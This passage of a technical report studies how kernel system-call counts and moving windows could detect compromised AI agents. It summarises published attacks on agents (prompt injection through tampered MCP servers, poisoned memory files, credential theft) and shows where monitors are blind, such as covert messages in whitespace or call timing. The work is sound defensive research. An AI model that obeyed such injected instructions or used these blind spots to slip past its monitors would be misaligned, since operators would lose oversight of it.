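Monitoring many features requires higher thresholds. If the monitor keeps 57 independent upward sums, one of them will raise a false alarm about every 16 windows, or twice per session. A standard approximation suggests that raising h from 5 to 9 would bring the interval between false alarms across all the sums back to about 900 windows. However, this also increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 windows to about 18.

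### Why agent traces break the tables

These run lengths assume that the windows are independent, that the feature is normally distributed and that the baseline mean and standard deviation are exactly right. Agent traces are likely to violate all three assumptions.

The assumption that counts are normally distributed fails most visibly. In the harmless sessions of King and colleagues, the median number of `openat` calls is 633, and 10% of sessions have more than 1,832. If the counts followed a normal distribution with these two values, 1% of sessions would have more than about 2,800 calls, but the actual threshold is 7,652. Taking logarithms of the counts first helps, but not equally for every call. The predicted threshold for `execve` is then 62, close to the actual 63, but the one for `openat` rises to only about 4,400. These figures are for whole sessions, but there is little reason to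 expect a better fit in short windows.

Rare calls cause a different problem. If a call occurs once in every hundred windows, its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation about 0.1. Each occurrence then has a z-score of about 10 and sets off an alarm, even though it is normal. Grouping rare calls or setting a minimum standard deviation reduces these false alarms.

Windows are not independent either. If a window of 100 events moves by 10 events at a time, neighbouring windows share 90 events. Even windows that don't overlap are correlated, because an agent works in phases. It may search a project, then compile it, then run tests, so a window with many distinct paths tends to be followed by another with many. Ten search windows in a row with a mean of 16 look exactly like the drift in the example.

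Correlation between windows makes the cumulative sum raise false alarms much more often. If neighbouring windows have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further window, a long sum has three times the variance it would have if the windows were independent. By a rough calculation, this cuts the interval between false alarms from about 931 windows to a few dozen.

Errors in the baseline are just as serious, because a method sensitive enough to find small drifts also reacts to small mistakes in the baseline. If the baseline mean is 12 but the agent's current, harmless task has a mean of 14, the sum raises a false alarm after about 38 windows, roughly once a session.

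Setting the threshold h by experiment is therefore better than taking it from a table. The operator can run the detector on harmless sessions that were not used for the baseline, note the highest S in each, and choose h so that only 1% of these values exceed it. The test should keep each session whole, because windows from the same session resemble each other. Even a large collection gives a rough threshold, because few sessions determine it. King and colleagues have 1,225 harmless sessions, and 1% of those is about 12.

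### The length of the window

A longer window has less relative noise but dilutes short events and delays the score. If an additive count, such as the number of `write` calls, has a standard deviation of 4 per 100 events and successive events are independent, its standard deviation over 1,600 events is 16, because it grows with the square root of the window length. A burst of 16 extra writes is four standard deviations in the short window but only one in the long window. A lasting increase of 4 writes per 100 events is one standard deviation in the short window and four in the long one. When events come in phases, the standard deviation grows faster than the square root of the window length, so the long window has less of an advantage for detecting lasting increases.

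A monitor that accumulates scores can keep the short window and still detect lasting changes. It can also overlap consecutive windows by half, so that any burst up to half a window long falls entirely within at least one window, but this overlap makes the scores more dependent on each other.

Detection takes time with either choice. Ten windows of 100 events make up almost 30% of an average session in King and colleagues' data, while credential theft can take only four calls, so accumulation is suited to ongoing activity.

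A window can also be too short to detect attacks with long pauses. Heinzl and Nissl describe CrossGuard, a detector that uses 15-minute windows. In its industrial test environment, the steps of an attack are 45 to 75 minutes apart, so no window can contain two of them. CrossGuard leaves the task of connecting the steps to another, unspecified system.

An agent attack can have similar gaps. King and colleagues include attacks in which a poisoned memory file injects its instructions again when the agent reads it in a new session. Keeping the cumulative sum between sessions would help only if the agent did little ordinary work in between. Without drift, a sum of 4 falls by about 0.5 per window on average, so it is near zero after eight windows, or 800 events.

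### Events, seconds, tool calls or sessions

A window with a fixed number of events always contains the same amount of data, which makes its noise easier to predict. But it removes information about speed, because 100 events make one window whether they take a second or an hour. The counts in such a window also add up to a constant, so an increase in `read` calls must lower the count of some other event.

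When windows are measured in seconds, the operator knows how long a score can take and can easily recognise a sudden burst. But many windows are nearly empty while the agent waits for the model, and a faster model raises every rate.

Tool calls match the structure of the agent's work better, but they vary enormously in size. One call may print a short file, while another compiles a project and makes thousands of system calls. The monitor also needs the agent's own log to find where each tool call begins and ends, so it can no longer rely on the kernel alone.

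King and colleagues score whole sessions partly because they can label a session as an attack but can't label the individual system calls within it. Whole-session scores are suitable for auditing finished sessions, but not for a monitor that has to intervene during a session.

Heinzl and Nissl distinguish the time an event happened from the time its record reached the monitor. If the monitor assigns records to time windows by arrival, a delay moves events into a later window and may create a false burst. If it uses the time of the event, it has to wait for late records. When records can be up to two seconds late, a window that ends at noon is complete only at two seconds past noon, and this wait adds to the detection delay.

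Heinzl and Nissl point out that even a trustworthy capture system can lose records when it reaches its capacity. Losses are most likely during heavy activity, so they would lower the counts just when a burst should raise them. Of 52 papers on detectors that use host events, none specified when its conclusions still hold if records are late or missing. For a count-based score, a partial remedy is to record gaps in the log and treat the affected windows as incomplete instead of quiet.

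### Three designs for agents

Developers have begun to build moving windows into agent software, though these mostly cover tool calls and security events. The documents for the three designs below define scores and rules but give no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

Zeph is an open-source AI agent whose code, in Zeph's *trajectory.rs* (2026), adds up warning signals over recent turns, a turn being one round of the agent's work. Each signal has a weight, and a signal that is a turns old counts for 0.85<sup>a</sup> times its weight:

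score = Σ 0.85<sup>a</sup> × weight

The resulting score resembles an exponentially weighted average, but it sums warnings and uses no baseline. A text match that strongly suggests an injection has weight 2.5. A refused tool call, an unusually high rate of tool calls and an unusually large number of distinct files read each have weight 1.5. At a score of 8, the agent refuses actions that it would otherwise allow. Four strong injection warnings in successive turns give a score of 7.97, so reaching 8 takes five. A high call rate alone would have to last ten turns, if the configured window is that long.

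Only the call rate and the number of files read are window statistics of the kind described here. The injection warnings depend on content, so the score is not content-blind. Any accumulated score can be lost when an agent starts a helper agent whose own score begins at zero, so once the score reaches an elevated level, the code passes part of it to the helper. However, the code resets the score to zero after a set number of consecutive turns at the critical level, at least four, even if new warnings are still coming in.

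Scarab, a system for running agents, uses a much simpler rule. Scarab's *Anomaly Detection* defines a "volume spike" as more than N tool calls by one agent in M seconds, with both numbers set by the operator. The rule uses no standard deviation or accumulation, so it can catch a sudden burst but not a small, lasting increase. Scarab reports the event to the agent's parent agent, and eventually to a person if no agent deals with it. Another of its rules counts actions that the kernel's security controls have blocked, which is closer to the system-call record than a count of tool calls.

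The most elaborate of the three is a proposal, *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), which defines a common format for agent events, baselines and deviation scores. It is an Internet-Draft from April 2026, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards. The draft is an individual submission, not a standard.

Sharif requires two baselines for each agent, and recommends a moving window of 24 hours and a reference window of 90 days. The short baseline reacts quickly to recent changes, but an attacker could shift it gradually until harmful behaviour looks normal. If an agent's event rate grows by 1% a day, a comparison with the previous day shows only a 1% increase, but after 90 days the rate is about 2.4 times its original value. Comparing the agent with both baselines makes this kind of poisoning harder to hide.

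Each baseline includes the mean, standard deviation and several percentiles of the number of events per minute, along with the mix of event types and the variety of tools. Including percentiles is sensible because the data have long tails. Software updates must generate their own signed events so that a monitor can distinguish an announced model change from an unexplained shift in behaviour.

The deviation score of an event runs from 0, for behaviour identical to the baseline, to 1, for the greatest deviation observed during the baseline period. It is a weighted combination of the event rate, the mix of event types, the choice of tool and the agreement with similar agents. Sharif leaves the weights to each implementation, so a score of 0.7 from one product may not represent the same deviation as 0.7 from another.

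## Which attacks on agents show in kernel statistics

The best evidence on which attacks show in kernel statistics comes from King and colleagues, whose recordings supplied many of the figures above. Their corpus, ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence), contains 4,047 sessions, some with an attack and some without. Their classifiers score finished sessions and mostly learned from labelled attacks, so the results help show how much information the counts contain, but not how well a live monitor with a baseline would work.

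### The attacks in the corpus

Every session ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, inside Claude Code. The agent could read, write and search files, run shell commands and fetch web pages. The median session lasted 8.8 seconds and the default limit was three minutes, so the corpus can't show a slow change over hours of work.

The attacks reached the agent by six routes. About half of the sessions involved an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. King and colleagues altered the code of 31 real servers, as an attacker who controlled the software package could. In the other sessions, the malicious instructions were in a file, a web page, a saved memory file, material retrieved over several steps, or the user's own request. The corpus counts a harmful user request as an attack, although this report treats it as misuse rather than compromise.

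Combining these routes with different harmful actions gives 17 threat models. Three of them produced no successful attack because the agent refused. King and colleagues also sorted the attacks by what a sensor could observe, which gives 12 attack mechanics in seven families:

| Family | Attack mechanics | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | The agent runs a shell command supplied by the attacker | 264 |
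| Credential theft | Reading credentials directly; copying them into a log; redirecting network traffic | 508 |
| Prompt injection | Instructions in tool descriptions; planted references in retrieved text; manipulated preferences | 195 |
| Directed writing | The agent writes what the attacker dictates | 162 |
| Resource exhaustion | Loops that start programs or fetch pages | 109 |
| Persistence | Poisoned audit logs; attacks that prepare a later stage | 35 |
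| Schema tampering | Changes to the inputs that a tool declares | 85 |

As a safety precaution, a laboratory server called a sinkhole intercepted all traffic that left a container, so calls to `connect` and `sendto` succeeded even when the destination did not exist. A real server might answer slowly or refuse the connection, and the program might then try again. King and colleagues acknowledge that four features would differ in a real deployment: the counts of `connect` and `sendto`, the ratio between them, and the number of outside addresses. The sinkhole also handled harmless web requests, so the network part of any baseline built from this corpus is artificial too.

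### When a session counts as an attack

Most attack designs come with a test for whether the attack took effect. A test for credential theft might check the kernel trace for an `openat` on a credentials file followed by a `sendto` to the attacker's address. Other tests check for a planted phrase in a tool description or in the agent's answer. Of the 141 attack designs, 70 have a test that uses only the kernel trace, and 57 have one that uses text at least in part. The remaining 14 have no test because the attacks leave no evidence in the kernel trace or the text.

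The labels follow from these tests:

| What happened in the session | Sessions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack was present | 1,225 | Harmless |
| The attack ran and the test found its effect | 1,358 | Attack |
| An attack was present, but the agent never used the tampered tool | 1,002 | Harmless |
| The attack ran, but its effect can't appear in the records | 66 | Harmless |
| The attack ran, but the test did not find the expected effect | 396 | Left out |

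This labelling favours attacks that leave traces. The 66 sessions with invisible effects include attacks that change only the text a tool returns, or that hide a message in blank spaces or in the timing of calls. All 66 are labelled "harmless", so missing them does not lower a detector's score. The labelling is also partly circular, because a test can require a minimum number of calls of one kind, and the classifiers also use the number of those calls as a feature.

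King and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by rescoring the trained detectors with the ambiguous sessions counted as attacks. For XGBoost, one of the classifiers described below, the kernel-only AUROC on unfamiliar families fell from 0.750 to 0.730. That AUROC is an average over seven families, and 225 of the 356 added sessions belong to one of them, command injection. The drop of 0.02 in the average could therefore reflect a drop of about 0.14 in that family alone. The check also leaves out the 66 attacks with invisible effects.

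When sessions in which the agent never used the tampered tool were also counted, the AUROC fell to 0.580. No attack code ran in those sessions, so the drop suggests that the classifier responds to what an attack does, not just to the presence of a tampered package.

### Known and unfamiliar families

The researchers tested each detector in two ways. In the first, they divided the sessions into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every attack mechanic appeared in both training and testing. The corpus has about 20 sessions per attack design, so a classifier had probably seen nearly every design during training.

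In the second test, they removed a whole attack family from training and tested on it. They also held out the harmless sessions that used the same tools as the removed attacks. They repeated this for all seven families and averaged the results. This test is closer to real use, because a defender can't collect examples of attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The simplest detectors use only the 57 kernel features listed in the previous section. AdaBoost and XGBoost combine 200 small decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the number of `execve` calls exceeds some value. TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks pretrained on tables of numbers. They take the labelled sessions as examples and classify new ones without further training. The language models instead take a text version of the kernel evidence as input.

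| Detector, kernel evidence only | Input | AUROC, known families | AUROC, unfamiliar families |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 57 numbers | 0.905 | 0.733 |
| XGBoost | 57 numbers | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| TabICL | 57 numbers | 0.947 | 0.764 |
| TabPFN | 57 numbers | 0.952 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-235B, given 14 examples | Text summary | 0.783 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the corpus | Text summary | 0.977 | 0.922 |

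The detectors that use only numbers score well above chance even on unfamiliar attack families, so the counts contain information about attacks in general. But XGBoost's score drops by 0.18 on unfamiliar families, which suggests that much of its success on known families comes from recognising particular attacks.

The ranking of the four detectors that use numbers is unreliable. Their standard errors, averaged over the families, are 0.08 to 0.09, several times the differences between neighbouring detectors. The average also gives the persistence family, with 35 attacks, the same weight as credential theft, with 508.

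Some attacks are much easier to detect than others. On known attack families, ten detectors using only kernel data averaged an AUROC of 0.976 for copying credentials into a log, but about 0.70 for planted references and manipulated preferences. Copying credentials requires additional file operations, whereas planting a reference mainly changes what the agent writes.

Using only kernel data, King and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama caught 82% of known attacks through tampered MCP servers at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers set the threshold on the same sessions they used for testing, and the model sees names as well as counts. They report no detection rate at a low false-positive rate for any other trained kernel-only detector, including those that use only the 57 features.

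Unlike an anomaly detector, these classifiers learn from labelled attacks, even in the test with unfamiliar families, where the attacks come from the other six. They can therefore learn that a combination of counts is suspicious even when it lies close to the centre of normal behaviour, where a z-score or a Mahalanobis distance is low by definition. The only detector in the study that learned from harmless sessions alone was a neural network that predicts the next system call, and its AUROC on unfamiliar families was 0.517. It relied on the order of the calls, so an anomaly score based on counts remains untested on this corpus.

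### How much the language model gained from names

The fine-tuned Llama appears to show that kernel evidence can be far more accurate than XGBoost suggests. However, the two detectors do not see the same evidence. Llama reads a summary with six fields:

- whether the capture worked
- the total number of events
- the count of each of the 14 system calls
- the number of distinct file paths
- every network address that the session contacted
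- every path under `/tmp` that it used

The last two fields contain actual names, so the model has access to some content. King and colleagues measured the effect of these names by replacing each outside address with one placeholder and most temporary paths with another, while keeping the counts and list lengths.

| Training summaries | Test summaries | AUROC, unfamiliar families | 95% interval |
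|---|---|---|---|
| With names | With names | 0.922 | 0.887–0.958 |
| With names | Names hidden | 0.620 | 0.551–0.690 |
| Names hidden | Names hidden | 0.759 | 0.686–0.836 |

The first and last rows give the fairest comparison. The result of 0.620 overstates how much names matter, because the model was trained with names and then tested without them. When names are hidden throughout, Llama's lead over XGBoost shrinks from 0.172 to 0.009, so almost all of that lead came from the names.

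The redacted summary still reveals some content, because it distinguishes outside addresses from local ones and Claude Code's own temporary files from others. Even with this information, Llama does no better than the detectors that use numbers. Five quite different models reach between 0.73 and 0.78 without names, so this is probably close to the best that whole-session counts allow when the attack family is unfamiliar.

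Some of the useful names may be artifacts of the experiment. Attacks that sent data out used addresses from three blocks reserved for documentation, which no real attacker would use. These addresses can explain little of the lead, because only 2.7% of the attack sessions triggered a rule for connections to them. The names of temporary files seem more likely to explain it. An attacker could change the addresses or the file names without changing the attack.

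### The difference lies in the upper tails

An average attack barely changes the session's totals. King and colleagues compared seven kernel features in the 1,225 sessions without an attack and the 1,358 successful attacks. Each cell below gives the harmless value first and the attack value second:

| Feature | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execve` calls | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
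| `clone` calls | 30 / 30 | 56 / 91 | 420 / 23,493 |
| `connect` calls | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| `sendto` calls | 24 / 28 | 75 / 74 | 241 / 251 |
| Outside addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |
| Paths under `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |
| `openat` calls | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |

The medians are nearly the same, but some of the 99th percentiles differ by a factor of several hundred. The extreme sessions are probably resource-exhaustion attacks, which make up 8% of the successful attacks and start programs or fetch pages in a loop. The values for `sendto` hardly differ even at the 99th percentile. This makes sense for credential theft, because one call is enough to send a short file.

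A threshold on any one of these features would catch few attacks. An `execve` threshold of 63, which about 1% of harmless sessions exceed, would catch at most a tenth of the attacks, because 90% of them have 26 calls or fewer. The same limit applies to all seven features, because for each one the 90th percentile of the attacks is below the 99th percentile of the harmless sessions.

King and colleagues conclude that the detectors separate attacks from harmless sessions in the upper tails, but too few attacks fall in the tail of any single feature to explain the results. If a tenth of the attacks scored above every harmless session and the rest were indistinguishable from harmless sessions, the AUROC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. For an AUROC of 0.75, half of the attacks would have to score above every harmless session. XGBoost must therefore use combinations of features, or features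 outside these seven. For example, it might flag sessions with an ordinary number of connections and an unusual share of writes.

This makes a simple sum of deviations look unpromising. On a logarithmic scale, the median attack is less than a tenth of a standard deviation above the median harmless session in `openat` calls. The cumulative sum in the previous section needed an average of 139 windows to detect even a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, but an average session in this corpus has only 35 windows of 100 events.

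Moving windows could still do better than session totals in some cases, because short bursts are hard to see in a total. A typical window of 100 events contains about 18 `openat` calls. Twenty extra calls in one window would more than double that number but add only 3% to the median session total. The published comparison covers only totals, so we don't yet know whether attacks on agents often produce such bursts.

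King and colleagues did not measure how long after the start of an attack a detector could have raised an alarm. An early alarm seems feasible for resource exhaustion. A session that starts 23,453 programs within the default three-minute limit averages at least 130 per second. At that rate, it passes 63 programs, the 99th percentile for harmless sessions, in about half a second. Credential theft leaves far less time. In the example from the first section, reading the file and sending the data took about five milliseconds, so even an immediate alarm would probably come after the secret had left the machine.

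### Transfer to a second agent

A detector that works on one agent may rely on patterns specific to that agent's software. To test this, King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different model, Devstral 2, in a small Python framework they wrote. The new sessions include 13 attack designs from five of the seven families. They trained or prompted each detector on one attack family from the original corpus and tested it on the same family with the new agent.

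| Detector | Evidence | Mean AUROC on the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B, given two examples | Kernel and text | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel only, with names | 0.849 |
| XGBoost | Kernel and text | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | Kernel and text | 0.662 |

Most of these results provide little evidence about content-blind detection, because three of the detectors also used the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript, and Llama read addresses and temporary paths. King and colleagues give only one figure for a detector that used the 57 kernel features alone. XGBoost reached 0.618 on command injection, compared with 0.941 when it also had text features. One attack family is too little to generalise from, but there is only weak evidence that a detector using counts alone transfers to another agent.

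The researchers traced TabPFN's low score to one feature, the number of paths under `/tmp`. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time, in the family with the worst transfer, to see which feature the result depended on most. The number of `/tmp` paths was never zero with Claude Code but was zero in 57% of sessions with the new framework. TabPFN's training data contained no zeros for this feature, and the model treated them as meaningful, although they reflected only the framework's design.

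The damage was uneven, with TabPFN scoring 0.418 on credential theft, worse than guessing, but 1.000 on directed writing. King and colleagues say XGBoost was less affected because its trees can leave out an unhelpful feature, while TabPFN weighs all features together. A Mahalanobis distance also combines all features, so it could be similarly vulnerable.

An anomaly detector has one advantage when an operator changes the agent's software. The operator can record harmless sessions with the new version and build a new baseline, in which creating no temporary files is normal. A classifier might also need new examples of attacks, which are harder to obtain.

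### Tests of moving windows

No published study appears to have tested moving-window counts of system calls on AI agents, so their detection rate, false-alarm rate and delay are unknown. The nearest experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who built baselines from normal runs and tested them on attacks that alter an agent's own stored files. Their detectors include STIDE, with sequences of six calls and a separate baseline for each kind of work, and the two statistical models of write sizes and timing described earlier. Each of these gives one decision per run. The experiment also includes runs in which the agent legitimately updates its files, so a detector that flags every update would catch all the attacks but raise false alarms on these runs.

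Bühler and colleagues compare summaries of whole runs and apply their security rules to single system calls, so neither analysis uses a moving window.

Other researchers do compare windows, but they use different data. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes monitors that summarise an agent's behaviour over a window and compare it with an adaptive baseline. It cites a 2025 study by Shukla in which such monitors detected goal drift, safety violations, sudden changes in trust and jumps in cost faster than fixed thresholds did. These problems concern the agent's overall conduct, so detecting them is little evidence that counts of `openat` or `connect` would reveal a compromise.

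*MCPShield* (2026) considers events closer to those this report covers. It compares a baseline window of tool use with a recent one and looks for signs such as new addresses, file writes and new processes. However, a language model assigns a drift score from 1 to 5 based on this evidence. Its prompt includes the caveat that new addresses can be harmless, so the score depends on the model's judgement rather than on a statistical distance.

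Testing a monitor on a single agent might also mislead if the monitor measures time in seconds. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) examines moving averages with a fixed half-life, the time after which an observation counts half as much. With a half-life of one minute, a new observation has a weight of about 1% if observations arrive every second, but 50% if they arrive every minute. The same monitor would therefore need many observations to react to a change in a fast agent, but would react strongly to a single observation from a slow one. A cumulative sum avoids this because it subtracts its allowance once per observation, however much time has passed.

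Suitable recordings for a direct test may become easier to obtain. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment that records system-level events while agents use real tools over many steps. It covers three agent frameworks and includes attacks that unfold over a long period, which are missing from the short sessions of King and colleagues. To measure detection delay, researchers would also need to mark when each attack begins to affect the agent's actions.

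## Why ordinary agent work raises alarms

A printing program does much the same thing with every job, so a detector can reasonably treat a new pattern of system calls as suspicious, but an agent writes new commands for each task. If a user asks it to convert a folder of images one day and to find a memory leak the next, the second session will contain programs, file counts and call sequences that the first did not, even though nobody has attacked the machine. A detector for agents therefore has to allow a lot of behaviour that is not in its baseline, and the more it allows, the harder it is to detect an attack.

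### Four sources of variation

Harmless sessions differ because the task changes, the model's output is partly random, someone upgrades the model or its tools, and the agent learns from earlier sessions. A baseline can account for some, but not all, of this variation.

A baseline can account for differences between tasks only if the training tasks resemble the later ones. Chen and colleagues counted how many of the agent's own state files (its memory, instructions and settings) changed in each harmless run. Coding runs changed 0.15 files on average, while runs in which the agent maintained its own configuration changed 2.09. A single baseline for both kinds of run has to treat anything from zero to three changes as normal.

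Randomness is easier to account for because it affects training runs and later runs in the same way. An operator can capture most of it by repeating each training task several times, but this widens the baseline. Suppose differences between tasks give a file count a standard deviation of 4, and randomness adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 3. The combined standard deviation is 5, so 12 extra file openings have a z-score of 2.4 instead of 3.

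An upgrade can shift many statistics at once and calls for a new baseline, but the operator at least knows when it happened.

Learned memory changes an agent's behavior gradually, with no single date marking the change. An agent that saves a note about where a project keeps its tests may search fewer files from then on, and one that remembers to run those tests after every edit will start more programs. A baseline can track this slow change only if it keeps updating. Changes to memory and settings are common, at least in the tasks Chen and colleagues chose, where 150 of 236 harmless runs changed at least one state file.

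### A test with new tasks

Chen and colleagues measured false alarms on agents most directly. They used openclaw-core, a lightweight version of the agent loop in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine. Each run started from a recorded copy of the agent's files, so nothing learned in one run carried over to the next. The false alarms therefore reflect new tasks and randomness, but not upgrades or accumulated memory.

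The harmless runs cover four kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Training runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Python exercises, checked by running tests | 45 | 15 |
| Knowledge work | Questions to answer from source material | 45 | 15 |
| Operations | Configuration of the agent itself and related chores | 51 | 15 |
| General assistance | Everyday work with files | 35 | 15 |

The 176 training runs come from 81 tasks. The 60 test runs come from 20 other tasks, each run three times. In 32 of the test runs, the agent changed at least one of its state files as part of its work, and in the other 28 it changed none.

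Another 55 runs are attacks, all of which damage or alter the state files. In 35 of them, the researchers put malicious content into a message, a file or a tool's output, and the agent saved some of it. In the other 20, they used the agent's account to perform operations such as deleting files or changing permissions, without first getting a model to do so.

### What the detectors flagged

Four of the detectors are established security tools or methods. AIDE compares snapshots of the state files taken before and after a run and reports any difference. Falco checks system calls against rules while the program runs. The rule used here was written for this test and fires when the agent's processes change a state file. STIDE looks for unfamiliar sequences of six system calls. UNICORN builds a graph of processes and files and raises an alarm when the graph is more than three standard deviations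 from normal.

The other five use the size and timing of writes to the state files. Two are statistical scores that need only harmless runs for training. The other three are small classifiers that are also trained on attacks: a logistic regression, a decision tree (CART) and a sum of small trees (FIGS).

| Detector | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | State changed | State unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
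| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 of 32 | 26 of 28 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 of 27 | 8 of 20 |
| Write score, one baseline | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Write score, baseline per kind of work | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
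| CART | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |
| FIGS | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 28 |

AIDE and Falco raised false alarms only when the agent had changed its state. They worked as designed, but a change is poor evidence of an attack when an agent updates its own memory. STIDE, by contrast, flagged 26 of the 28 runs in which no state file changed, so it was reacting to ordinary variation in how programs ran.

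Some detection rates have smaller denominators because UNICORN could not process every graph and the five write-based detectors need a write of known size, which only 23 of the 55 attacks contain. CART, one of those five, detected 15 attacks, which is 65% of the 23 but 27% of all 55. It would raise no alarm for the other 32. Its false-positive rate also depends on the mix of work. The rate is 5% across all harmless runs but 9% among those with a write, because the 28 runs without one could not trigger it.

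### Scoring the size and timing of a write

The statistical score is the nearest thing in this experiment to the z-scores of a moving window, although it judges one write at a time. For each combination of file and operation, Chen and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of two quantities in the training runs. One is s, the change in the file's size in bytes. The other is q, the logarithm of the time since the previous write of the same kind to the same file. The score is

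score = max( |s − μ<sub>s</sub>| / σ<sub>s</sub> , |q − μ<sub>q</sub>| / σ<sub>q</sub> )

and a single write with a score of 2 or more flags the whole run. They set σ<sub>s</sub> to at least one byte and at least 10% of the mean change, because otherwise a file that always grew by the same amount would produce an alarm at the smallest difference. A combination of file and operation that is missing from the baseline always raises an alarm. If there was no earlier write, the score uses size alone.

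Suppose notes added to a memory file average 200 bytes, with a standard deviation of 60. A poisoned note of 260 bytes scores 1 if its timing is ordinary, so it passes. An attack that removes 1,500 bytes scores 28. The method can therefore catch crude damage, but it is unlikely to catch an attacker who writes a note of normal length.

Some of the false alarms come from the low threshold of two standard deviations. A normally distributed variable lies further than that from its mean in 4.6% of cases. Harmless runs that changed state made about two writes each, so even a perfect baseline would flag about 9% of them on size alone, and up to 17% if the timing term were always available. The observed rates were 31% with one baseline for all work and 22% with a separate baseline for each kind of work. A higher threshold would probably remove many of these alarms, along with some detections.

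### Separate baselines for each kind of work

Splitting the baseline by kind of work reduced false alarms from 10 to 7 of 60 harmless runs and raised detections from 19 to 20 of 23 attacks. These changes are encouraging but small, and the 95% intervals for the two false-positive rates, 5% to 32% before the split and 0% to 27% after, largely overlap.

Splitting the baseline by kind of work makes each baseline narrower but leaves less data for each. The monitor also has to select the right baseline. That is simple if an operator runs a coding agent and an office agent under separate accounts, but a general assistant may do both kinds of work in one session. If the monitor read the user's request to choose a baseline, it would no longer be content-blind.

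*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes DynaHug, which uses system calls to detect malicious code in machine-learning model files. It loads each file in a sandbox, records which calls occur and how often, and compares them with the calls made by harmless models. It needs a separately trained classifier for each category of model, such as text generation. Agent sessions vary far more than model loading does, so a detector for agents would probably need to divide their work into categories at least as narrow.

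Some profiles are even narrower and cover individual programs and files. Yan, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProvAgent* that anomaly detectors often mistake legitimate variety for an attack because they put unlike things in one class. The file-printing tool `cat` and the web server nginx are both processes, but `cat` mainly reads files, while nginx handles network traffic. Their system learns what is normal for each process name, file path or port. This should help with an agent's standard tools, but the profiles depend on names, and scripts that the model writes remain a problem.

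### How much of STIDE's failure is due to the set-up

STIDE flagged 97% of the harmless runs. At least some of these false alarms were due to how the test was set up, so the rate alone doesn't show that anomaly detection is unsuitable for agents.

Each baseline came from only 35 to 51 runs on about 20 different tasks. The 1998 experiments on lpr, a print program much simpler than an agent, used 700 jobs and still gave about one false alarm per 100 jobs. More training would presumably have helped, but results from a single training size don't show how much. To find out, one could build baselines from 10, 20 and 40 tasks and test each on the same new tasks. If the false-positive rate were still falling steeply at 40 tasks, the baseline would be too small, but if it had levelled off near 97%, more data would be of little use.

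The alarm rule was also very strict. According to the appendix of Chen and colleagues, one unfamiliar sequence anywhere in a core program was enough to flag a run. The original STIDE instead counted mismatches among the last 20 sequences. Suppose a run contains 3,500 sequences and each has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of being unfamiliar. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999<sup>3500</sup> = 97%

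A baseline that covered 99.9% of normal sequences could therefore produce the observed result. Real mismatches come in clusters, so coverage may have been lower. The calculation still shows that a yes-or-no decision over a whole run gives little information about how many mismatches the run contains.

Under the strict rule, STIDE's perfect score is also little evidence that it detected the attacks. If the rule flags 97% of harmless runs because of ordinary novelty, it should flag about 53 of 55 attack runs even when the attack adds nothing unusual. It would flag all 55 by chance about 15% of the time.

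However, the set-up made STIDE's task easier by checking only a fixed set of core programs for each kind of work. A tool that the agent had never used before could not cause a false alarm by itself, and the unfamiliar sequences came from programs that the baseline already covered. The next-call predictor that King and colleagues trained on harmless sessions was also barely better than guessing. Together, these results are strong evidence against judging agents by unfamiliar short sequences, but weaker evidence against using counts, which need not change when a familiar amount of activity happens in a new order.

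The choice of attacks matters more for the other detectors. All 55 attacks target files that the agent may legitimately change, which is about the hardest case for a monitor that can't read the new content. An attack that sent files to an unknown server or started thousands of programs would differ more from normal work. Testing such attacks would raise the detection rates but not reduce the number of false alarms, because those come from the harmless runs.

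### Few attacks among many sessions

Even CART's false-positive rate of 5%, one of the two lowest in the table, would be a problem in practice because most sessions are harmless. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to this problem. The share of alarms that are real is

P(attack | alarm) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of runs with an attack (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

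Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an attack, and the detector matches CART's rates, catching 65% of attacks and raising false alarms on 5% of attack-free runs. In 1,000 runs, it would detect 0.65 attacks on average and raise about 50 false alarms, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. A reviewer would check about 78 alarms for every attack found.

Better detection barely helps. If the detector caught every attack, the share of real alarms would rise only to 2%. Fewer false alarms help a great deal:

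| False-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Real alarms if 1 run in 1,000 is attacked | Real alarms if 1 run in 100 is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 1% | 10 | 6% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 39% | 87% |
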